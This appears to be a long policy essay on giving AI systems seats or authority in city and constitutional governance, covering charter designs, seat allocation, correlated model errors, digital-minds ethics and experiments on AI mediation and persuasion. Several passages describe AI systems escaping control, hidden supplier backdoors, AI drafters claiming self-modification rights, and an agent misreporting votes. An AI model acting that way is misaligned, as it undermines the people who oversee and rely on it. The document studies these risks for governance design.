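An AI system can have a constitutional role without being a person or a voter. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already act as centres of power, so checks and balances should cover them as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. The paper makes no claim about whether these systems are conscious or are persons.

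Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, proposes a charter called the Gardener Federation. Under it, a superintelligent system makes recommendations, and a separate bureau has to challenge every one. Registered AI systems can force a review of an order by submitting a mathematical proof that the order breaks the limits on their own conduct, but Assis says this is "not a vote or a veto".

The same charter could put an AI system in charge during an emergency. Officials keep a sealed list of 7 to 20 candidates, at least one of them an AI system if any qualifies. In a crisis, a human guidance body and a transparency tribunal meet together and can activate the emergency power if two-thirds of each agree. Those who vote yes give up their institutional roles until the outcome is clear, which should discourage casual use. A randomly chosen candidate then takes command for 72 hours. That candidate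 cannot rewrite the charter, alter the records, extend the term or give orders that outlast it.

The charter also has a rule against irreversible acts. Reversing a decision must cost no more than making it did, adjusted for the decision's scope and speed. Before any act, software works out how to undo it, and blocks the act if it finds no way. Nobody can amend this rule. The cost of reversing the water handover would depend on when the city did it. Cancelling the contract after a month would be cheap, but after 20 years the city would have to train a new workforce.

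The 72-hour limit offers limited protection, because an order's effects can last after the order expires. For example, a reservoir that the temporary commander empties on the first day may still be empty on the fourth. The rollback rule is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the software recognises every irreversible effect in advance, during an emergency. Assis doesn't answer this objection, but does admit that large language models cannot honestly produce the formal proofs the charter requires of AI systems, and that nobody has set the thresholds for declaring a crisis. Assis also says the federation could not be deployed today, partly because its limits on concentrated power would bind the organisations best able to build it.

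### Standing authority for a superintelligent system

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the most powerful role for an AI, one held by a system far more capable than any human institution at most government work. Rost assumes that efforts to prevent superintelligence might fail and asks whether any such role could then be acceptable. Rost evaluates the arrangement but doesn't recommend it.

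Its division of authority has five conditions. The AI system holds a defined role within several levels of government. A constitution limits it to a stated field, such as checking compliance with treaties or monitoring risks to human survival. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else. Humans can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role. The arrangement ends unless it is periodically reauthorised.

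This scheme has no chambers. Rost doesn't say who would introduce a measure, how large a majority could suspend the system, or how often it would need renewal. In its own field, the system would make binding decisions without a human vote on each. For example, if it found that a country had broken a treaty, the finding would stand unless human institutions overrode it.

Rost tests the arrangement against six requirements and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better design might fix two of these. Several AI systems that check one another could replace a single point of failure, and independent courts could keep the system within its field. The other two seem harder to fix. Citizens could not assess reasons that no human can follow, and they could not effectively contest the decisions of a system that outperforms them at everything, even if it always treated them well.

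For anyone writing a charter, the paper's most useful argument is that separate checks can fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. Those checks work independently because the legislators can judge how the bank is doing. If they can't judge an AI system's performance, then its disclosures, its testimony and the threat of dismissal all lose their force at once. A human-only chamber that had to approve an AI chamber's measures would have the same problem, because it might not know when to vote no.

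The system's field could also grow past its original limits without anyone breaking the rules. If an AI operator did a good job running the city's water supply, the Assembly might give it the power grid, then the hospitals. Each vote would be democratic, but after enough of them the elected members would have little left to decide.

Rost and Assis draw opposite lessons from ancient Rome, where the Senate could have a dictator appointed for up to six months. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Assis, following Machiavelli, thinks the office was safe because its legal limits made the holder's virtue unnecessary, and wants to use cryptography for the same purpose. Rost thinks the limits held because the dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Rost's argument is stronger, because Assis also says the office failed when Roman civic virtue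 decayed. Cryptography can make a key expire, but it can't by itself stop a very capable system from finding another way to keep control.

An obvious objection to Rost is that the conclusion is built in, since the tests come from democratic theory and the system being tested is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and criminal sentencing algorithms doing worse. This shows that the tests can be passed, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to break the usual methods of oversight, so it is no surprise that oversight fails under a radical gap. People drafting a charter need to know whether a particular AI system has reached that point in a particular field. People can often check an answer they couldn't have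 found, such as a long proof that a simple program can verify. Rost allows for something like this by suggesting that a radically more capable system should work only where people can judge it by results.

### How the designs compare

The designs differ in when humans exercise control. In the synthetic chamber, humans apparently decide after hearing from the AI systems. AgentCity and Rost's arrangement let AI decisions take effect and rely on humans to intervene afterwards, which is faster but offers little protection if the harm cannot be undone. The city's charter requires the human-only Assembly to approve every measure before it takes effect.

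| Design | AI role | Human power to stop a measure | Amendment rule | Evidence of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic chamber | Advisers with competing opinions | Legislators appear to keep the vote | None in the abstract | Art and research projects with political chatbots |
| Habermolt | Delegates that write, propose and rank statements | Users can change or withdraw their own agent's contributions; no veto over the result | None for users; the developers control the platform | 140 deliberations on a public website |
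| AI political proxies | Delegates that debate and vote | Citizens can vote directly on issues they choose; no separate veto | None | None |
| AgentCity | Members of a legislature for AI agents | A human panel can freeze operations | Only humans can change the constitution and procedures | Five-agent pilots; main experiments in progress in April 2026 |
| Gardener Federation | Advisers that can force a review; possible holder of a 72-hour crisis power | Two bodies must each approve the crisis power by two-thirds | Nobody can amend the reversibility rule | None |
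| Rost's bounded authority | Decision-maker in one limited field | Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve the role | None, but the role needs periodic renewal | None; a thought experiment |

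## How should AI seats be allocated, counted and controlled?

The fictional city's charter gives AI members 30 of the Review Chamber's 60 seats. If every running copy of an AI system had a vote instead, the company bidding for the city's water contract could rent more servers the night before a vote and outvote the residents.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that AI systems with experiences and interests of their own could multiply until they vastly outnumbered humans. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and property rights. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom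 and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate their production.

AI systems with no experiences raise the same problem, since a program doesn't need a mind to cast a vote.

### Limiting the number of votes

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of AI seats in the charter, as the city does, so that extra copies of a model bring no extra votes. But the contest is then over who fills those seats, and all 30 AI members could still be copies of one model.

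Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If a system with one vote made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, so the system would gain nothing by copying. This rule works well while the copies are identical, but after years of separate experience they might disagree about most things, and each could reasonably ask for a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss permits and quotas for creating new minds, but a single city could hardly enforce these against a company with servers abroad.

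Another option is to tie each AI vote to a human. Under Lavi's proposal of one AI delegate per citizen, the number of delegates can't exceed the number of citizens. The city could adapt this to 30 seats by dividing its residents into 30 equal districts. Lavi's main worry is that whoever builds and runs the central system would then have to step aside and give up the power that came with it, which Lavi calls almost paradoxical. The delegates would also get most of their information from digital media, so anyone who could manipulate those sources could shift many votes at once.

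The charter could instead allow one seat per model family (models that share a developer or a design). This should bring in more varied judgments, but families can be hard to tell apart. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A charter that went by brand names would have given each a seat. To do better, the city would need to know how suppliers had trained their models, and suppliers often keep that secret.

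### What a bloc of AI members can do

Copies of one model given the same instructions will probably vote together most of the time. The effect of this depends on how many seats they hold. In the table, all 60 members vote and a measure needs 31 votes to pass.

| AI seats | Human seats | Human votes the AI bloc needs to pass a measure | Human votes it needs to block one | Human votes needed to pass a measure against the bloc |
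|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| 20 | 40 | 11 | 10 | 31 |
| 15 | 45 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| 5 | 55 | 26 | 25 | 31 |

With 30 seats, the AI bloc needs only one of the 30 human votes to approve the water handover. With 15 seats, it needs 16 of 45, or just over a third. That is a large improvement, but a bloc of 15 is still powerful when the humans are divided. If each of the 45 human members voted by coin toss, the bloc would get the result it wanted at least 98% of the time. A disciplined party with 31 of the human seats, however, could ignore the bloc.

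Bloc voting alone isn't a reason to exclude AI members, since human parties also vote in blocs. But fifteen copies of one model are much less likely to split than the members of a party, who can rebel individually and answer to different voters.

The charter could also count human and AI votes separately. If a measure needed a majority of the humans as well as of the whole chamber, the 30 AI members would need 16 humans to pass the handover, instead of one. They could still block it by themselves. Requiring a majority within each group would make blocking easier, because 15 AI members could stop a measure, whereas under the simple rule it takes all 30. To let AI members delay a measure but not defeat it, the city could replace their absolute veto with a suspensive one, under which a majority of the human members could pass the measure in a second vote a month later.

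The city could publish separate totals for human and AI votes even if they have no legal effect. Residents would then know when the AI votes had changed a result.

### How much information do 30 AI votes carry?

One argument for having many AI members is that a large group may judge better than a single member. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Suppose each of the 30 AI members has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether the city could ever take its water system back. If they judge independently, at least 16 will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

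This advantage shrinks if the votes are correlated, meaning that they tend to be right or wrong together. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the chance that it is right. The average score of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so it becomes more stable as n grows. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is larger, p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is

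n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Thirty votes with a correlation of r = 0.6 are worth 30/18.4, or about 1.6, independent votes. More seats would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/r. A thousand AI members with the same correlation would still be worth less than 1.7 independent votes.

The formula assumes that every vote is equally likely to be right and that every pair is equally correlated. It measures how stable the average is, which doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. For example, if the 30 AI members all follow one shared judgment on a random 60% of questions and judge independently on the rest, the correlation is 0.6. The majority is then right about 88% of the time, which is higher than a single member's 80% but well below 99.9%.

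It also assumes that the question has a right answer. Whether lower water bills now justify some risk to residents in 20 years is partly a question of values, and the number of effective votes means little for that part. Correlation still matters there, because it gives one set of values many votes.

### Measurements of shared errors

Two models that both say yes to true statements and no to false ones agree because both are accurate, but researchers can easily mistake that agreement for dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates correlation separately for correct and incorrect items. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models sorting software packages were worth only 1.6 independent evaluations, but it seems to pool relevant and irrelevant packages,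 so the true figure may be higher.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how strongly the models' errors correlate. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the predicted figure was 94%. Hard items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

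The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. So if the Review Chamber's AI members voted 30 to 0 for the handover, the city shouldn't treat this as 30 independent endorsements.

Limiting each model family to one seat wouldn't have solved the problem. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, their combined worth fell to 1.93 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking all nine models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

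Adding models doesn't help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same kinds of task and found that they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes by a measure like Kohli's. The numbers were higher when they compared the panel with the full spread of human opinion on each item. By those measures, it was worth 2.3 to 3.75 human answers in accuracy and 4.2 to 6.5 in diversity. A charter that required a minimum number of "independent" AI votes would have to specify the measure, or suppliers would choose whichever gave the highest number.

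Most of these tests use short questions about language, which are very different from legislation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, is more relevant because it uses legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

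The water handover would also require forecasts, such as whether the operator will still be in business in 20 years. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At those correlations, 30 humans would be worth roughly three to eight independent votes. Human members are also far from independent, but they seem to add more to one another's judgment than AI members do.

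These studies mostly tested models that are no longer the strongest. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be more alike. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for whether the same company built them. On one set of questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

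If the city wants AI members for their judgment, it has little reason to seat 30, since Kohli's panel had already reached 1.96 effective votes with five models. The city should also choose its AI members as a group. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each. The replacements individually ranked 15th or lower, but the panels became 25% to 56% more diverse and slightly more accurate. With five AI seats out of 60, the city would keep most of the benefit, and the AI bloc would need the votes of 26 of the 55 humans to pass anything.

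### Who controls an AI member?

Where the law allows AI members, somebody has to choose them, write their instructions, update them and remove them. Any one of these powers could give its holder more influence than a seat would.

If the Assembly picked the AI members, its majority could choose systems that agreed with it, and the Review Chamber would be a weak check. An independent commission could choose them instead, and could exclude suppliers that want city contracts. That might leave few candidates, since a company that builds strong models may well want a contract to run the water system. A cap on seats per supplier would be easier to apply. If no supplier could fill more than six of the 30 AI seats, one company's systems would need votes from 25 of the other 54 members to pass a measure. But the cap would fail if several suppliers quietly licensed the same model, and the Assembly's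 AI advisers might run on that model as well.

An AI member needs standing instructions about whom it serves and what it should weigh. Anyone who can rewrite them just before the water vote can effectively cast its vote. The city could publish the instructions, require a recorded vote to change them, and forbid changes while a measure is pending.

Updates are harder to handle because a new version of a model may differ from the old one a great deal or hardly at all, and its version number doesn't show which. A human member who changes her mind keeps her seat, but if every updated model kept its seat, a supplier could replace all its members overnight. If every update vacated the seat, the city would put off fixing known flaws. The city could run both versions on past measures and require a new appointment if their votes differed too often. This would catch careless changes, but a supplier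 that knew the test could preserve the old votes and change how the model handled new kinds of question.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could review later changes, observe their effects, and then approve or veto them. They propose this to protect the mind, but a charter could use the same procedure to protect an AI's seat. The earlier version might share a hidden flaw with its successor, so humans would still need the final say.

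A supplier could also influence a vote by switching its systems off. If a measure needs 31 votes however many members are present, and one supplier runs all 30 AI members, an outage blocks every measure because only 30 humans remain. If a measure needs only a majority of those voting, the same outage lets 16 humans pass it. A supplier could therefore withdraw its systems for the day if it expected them to vote against a measure it wanted. To prevent this, the city would need the right to run the models on computers it controls, or substitutes ready to take their seats.

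Hidden functions may be the most serious threat. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. The parties could build the system together, but this fails if one can't detect a weakness the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less expert party could build the system and the more expert one inspect it, but the less expert party may be unable to build one that is good enough. A city facing a large AI company has both problems, because it can't build a leading model and probably couldn't find a well-hidden instruction to favour the company's bids. Several cities could share a team of inspectors, which would narrow the gap in expertise but might not close it.

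Even an honest supplier can't fully protect a model from outsiders. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them until an attack worked, then use it on every other copy. Lobbyists can't do this to a human senator, who can't be copied. Publishing the model would help independent experts look for hidden functions, but it would also let any lobbyist test attacks on a copy.

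### Do AI systems have a claim to seats of their own?

The city's AI seats exist to serve its residents. Another argument for AI seats is that some AI systems may deserve a say in laws that govern them. *Artificial Persons* bases this on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that anyone counts as a full and equal member of society if they have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, roughly the ability to form and pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life. The paper argues that an AI system could have both without being able to feel anything.

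Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion by arguing that two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. On either view, a government that could restrict or delete such beings without giving them any voice would be hard to defend.

These arguments don't show that existing systems deserve seats. *Artificial Persons* doubts that today's AI agents have the two capacities, and expects future systems to acquire them only if developers deliberately build them in. The capacities also have to persist, so a system that runs for a few minutes and then disappears might not qualify.

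For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The median estimate was a 20% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. Most respondents expected many such systems to claim experiences or rights, but they expected only limited public support for full civil rights. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

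The city would make a serious mistake if it refused seats to AIs that are real persons, because it would be ruling them without their consent. Giving seats to systems with no interests of their own would also be a serious mistake, since their votes would effectively go to whoever designed them.

The designer's influence is a problem even if the systems are persons. A company could build AI systems that sincerely want whatever benefits the company, so even their honest votes would serve its interests. Parents and schools also shape human preferences, but parents can't set a child's political views precisely or produce a million children who share them.

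Shulman and Bostrom think that shaping an AI system's preferences may sometimes be acceptable, partly because developers have to give it some preferences and there may be no natural default. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* is more critical, arguing that the methods developers use to make AI systems safe, including changing their goals, could seriously wrong any system that merits moral consideration. This is a problem for a charter because AI systems' votes aren't fully their own if developers shape them closely, but the systems may use their votes against humans if developers don't.

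Human security is the strongest reason to limit AI votes even if the systems are persons. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They expect advanced AI to create so much wealth that humans could still do extremely well. But 0.01% of the votes would not protect humans, so they would need a veto or guaranteed rights. The city's human-only Assembly already has a veto, but a veto can't stop AI members from blocking a measure that humans need, such as one to switch off a failing water operator.

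Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing other humans. A permanent human veto might be prudent now but become unjust if AI systems turn out to be persons who pose no threat.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a reply to Bostrom and Shulman, objects that their list of propositions is too anthropomorphic and compares it to trying to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings that may not fit its categories. Allocating seats raises this problem because a seat belongs to one member, but a system that runs as a thousand copies with a shared memory could be one member, a thousand, or something in between.

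*Artificial Persons* tentatively favours recognising artificial persons, if they come to exist, without giving them exactly the same rights as humans. For the city, this could mean giving AI systems a right to be heard on measures that affect them, with a human advocate to check that a supplier isn't speaking through them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting to design institutions for digital beings early, because rapid progress may leave little time later. A right to be heard is a cautious start because the city can extend it if the evidence grows stronger. Votes are harder to withdraw, since AI members could vote on whether to keep them.

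## Do mixed bodies decide better than human-only ones, and would people accept them?

Nobody seems to have compared a legislature that has AI members with one that doesn't. The evidence comes from experiments on smaller tasks, and it bears on three questions. Accuracy is whether a body judges correctly, for example about whether the city could take its water system back after 20 years. The quality of deliberation is whether members listen to one another's reasons and take minorities seriously. Legitimacy is whether a body has the right to make rules for people, and whether those people accept it. A body can do well on one and badly on another, since an AI chamber that forecast water bills perfectly would still have no mandate from the residents who paid them.

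### Accuracy

Most of the experiments on accuracy have people do a task with help from an AI system. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments. To pool results from different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either humans alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23), as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports.

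One of those experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). People working with the AI sometimes overruled it when it was right. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), summarizing the meta-analysis, notes that where people were better judges than the AI, the combination typically beat both.

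These results are now mostly of historical interest because the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and largely tested older systems that sort items into categories. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall difference between humans and AI working together and the better of the two working alone.

The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), pooling 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, and found much the same pattern. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on far less evidence, 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested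 the AI by itself. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20.

The update warrants some caution. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over humans alone, which can be a sign that the average is too high. Because peer review takes time, few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of late 2026.

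None of the tasks was to pass a law. In a typical experiment, one person sees the AI's output and then decides, which is closer to a human-only body with AI advisers than to a mixed body. How much an adviser helps depends on how well the human can tell when to take its advice, while an AI member's vote counts whether or not the humans trust it.

Going by the hotel-review figures, three people who judged a review independently and took a majority vote would be right about 57% of the time. Replacing one of them with the AI would raise that to 66%, which is still below the 73% that the AI achieves alone, because the two humans can outvote it. So on a factual question, a mixed body could be more accurate than a human-only one but less accurate than an all-AI one. More AI votes would add little if they shared the same errors.

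### Knowing when to trust an adviser

A human-only body with AI advisers has the opposite problem when the advice is bad, because its members rely on it too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience helped, but even experienced radiologists did much worse. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

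This is worrying for legislatures because radiologists are specialists who read such images every day, while a member of the city's Assembly may vote on a 20-year utility contract once in a career. But a radiologist usually reads alone, and an assembly has opponents with a motive to find the mistake.

People can learn when to trust an AI if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that few experiments had given participants such feedback. Those that did showed somewhat better results relative to the better of the human or the AI working alone, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint performance when people also got feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't.

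Feedback on an irreversible decision comes too late to correct it. If an AI adviser tells the Assembly that the city could retrain its water operators within a year, nobody will find out whether that was right until the city needs the operators. The best available substitute may be the adviser's record on shorter-term forecasts, such as next year's repair costs, but a good record on those doesn't guarantee accuracy over longer periods.

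Dividing the work between humans and AI may help more than giving both the same job. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when the two handled different parts of a task. A legislature could leave cost estimates to the AI and let humans choose between lower bills and greater resilience. This finding is exploratory, though, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

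### An AI mediator

The best-known experiments on AI and political deliberation use Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It tries to write a statement that a divided group will endorse, and it doesn't vote or argue for a side. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 adults in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

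Participants worked in groups, usually of five, and each wrote a private opinion. One language model then produced many candidate statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used those predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked these themselves, criticised the winner in writing, and then ranked revised statements. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

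To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first drafts in about two-thirds of cases. Groups moved closer to agreement after using the AI, but not after only exchanging opinions.

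A 56% to 44% preference for the machine is fairly modest. The human mediators were also ordinary participants, not professionals, though they had some training and the promise of a bonus. The result therefore doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced committee chair.

The task somewhat resembles a committee drafting a resolution, except that the statements bound nobody, and participants had no voters to please and nothing to gain by holding out. In the city's Assembly, a party with 51 votes could ignore the common ground and pass its own text.

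The researchers discuss these and other limits in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the system assumes people state their opinions sincerely, so someone who learned how it worked might exaggerate to pull the statement their way. The system also combines opinions without checking whether they rest on facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. After the round of critiques, it gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. Some people would welcome this as a protection for minorities, and others would consider it an unfair advantage.

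Larger groups bring further problems. A statement that has to please a thousand people may have little content, and it would be hard to check against the opinions people submitted. The later paper suggests working in stages. A thousand residents could split into 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then look for common ground between tables. Residents could inspect the statement at each stage, but nobody has yet shown that the process works.

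Participants also never talk to each other, which protects shy people from pressure but gives everyone little chance to build trust. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Legislators depend on these relationships. A member who gives way on a water contract this year expects her colleagues to remember it at the next budget.

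### Assemblies of AI agents

*Can AI agents make law?* offers a rough idea of what would happen in a chamber with no humans. Ricaud and Galushko asked groups of AI agents to draft a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one language model played every character, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. The characters wrote proposals, reacted to them, argued, and voted on each clause of the secretary's draft. The sessions used six model families and produced 627 clauses.

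The drafts looked competent. In every session the agents prohibited "digital slavery", and in most they covered due process and protection for vulnerable agents. But they often borrowed the language of human law without the institutions that make it work. Of 86 clauses on when an agent could be shut down, only 18 specified who could do it. The drafts were also weak on self-modification, which an AI safety researcher would probably regard as one of the most dangerous powers an AI could have. Of 49 clauses on the subject, 41 made it a right and none banned it.

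The procedure influenced the results in ways a chamber would want to avoid. One character always spoke first, only because its file came first alphabetically. It supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a proposal, while the others supplied about 15% each. Half the sessions included an authoritarian character who was supposed to oppose the rest, but in two of the six model families it voted for everything. The secretary sometimes misreported the votes.

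Humans appeared in only 13 of the 40 constitutions, but the instructions described a world owned by AI agents and did not list humans among those with rights and duties. This suggests that if the drafters of a charter want an AI chamber to protect people or answer to them, they have to write that into the chamber's instructions.

The experiment is weak evidence on whether AI chambers would be worse than human ones, because no human assembly did the same task. The models were not the strongest available, and a single model played all the parts, so the debates had less variety than a chamber with models from several suppliers might have. The drafts also had no consequences for anyone.

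### AI systems as persuaders

Seat counts are a poor guide to power if some members can change other members' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems do this, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The team was mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

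In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

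Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind it. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over them disappeared.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits, and about 12 when held to a human pace. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. A legislature would therefore be unwise to assume that an AI wins arguments because it is right.

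The AI could also change what people did. In the last experiment, each person had £1 that they could keep or give to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. They detected no lasting effect on donations.

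These conversations resemble lobbying more than a debate in a chamber. Each person heard from one persuader, and no opponent argued back. The persuaders were strangers, and all the conversations were in writing. Elected members usually know more about the issues and have parties that expect their loyalty. The AI still led among people who already knew more about the issue, though by somewhat less (5.4 points against 7.0).

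### Why a human majority may not be enough

Suppose the city reduces the AI seats in its Review Chamber from 30 to 15, so that humans hold 45 of the 60. Twelve humans and all 15 AI members support the handover of the water system, which gives the measure 27 of the 31 votes it needs. The AI members need to persuade only 4 of the 33 human opponents, or about 12%. In the experiments, 48% of initial opponents supported the proposal after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Elected members would presumably be harder to persuade, but the AI members would have months to try.

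If all 60 members of the chamber were human and the AIs could only advise, the same level of support would give the handover 16 votes. The advisers would then have to persuade 15 of the 44 opponents, or about a third. Removing the AI votes makes the handover harder to pass, but sufficiently persuasive advisers could still win a majority for it.

An adviser may even have some advantages over a member in influencing votes. Members speak in public, where opponents can answer them, but an adviser can talk to each human privately, use a different argument with each, and draft the options they choose between. If both chambers use the same adviser, it can influence both majorities at once. The company that supplies it could have the same influence by deciding which positions the model will and won't argue for.

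Besides a majority of votes, then, humans need sources of information that the AI doesn't control and enough time to think. The experiments suggest a fairly simple rule limiting how much AI members and advisers can write in a debate. A charter could also give each side its own AI adviser, or require a gap between the debate and the vote. The follow-up survey gives some support for a gap, because the effects faded. But it doesn't show how quickly, and participants had no further contact with the researchers' AI systems, whereas a legislator might consult an AI every day.

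### Would people accept AI members?

The survey closest to this question predates modern chatbots. In 2021, IE University's Center for the Governance of Change asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI, and published the results in *European Tech Insights*. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of respondents in Britain and 60% in the United States were against.

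This result doesn't establish that a majority supports a mixed chamber. The question combined adding AI seats with having fewer politicians, and some respondents may have liked only the idea of fewer politicians. Respondents also didn't have to consider who would build the AI or what would happen when it voted against them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment in which 572 people judged decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. They tended to regard the AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as the politicians on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, but thought that politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. This suggests that people would accept mixed bodies more readily than all-AI chambers. However, the exercise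 was hypothetical, and people may be more tolerant of an arrangement they read about than of one that governs them.

People's reactions also depend on what the AI does, and it is much easier to accept a draft from an AI than to accept being outvoted by one. British participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often endorsed group statements that they knew an algorithm had written, but they could reject any statement they disliked.

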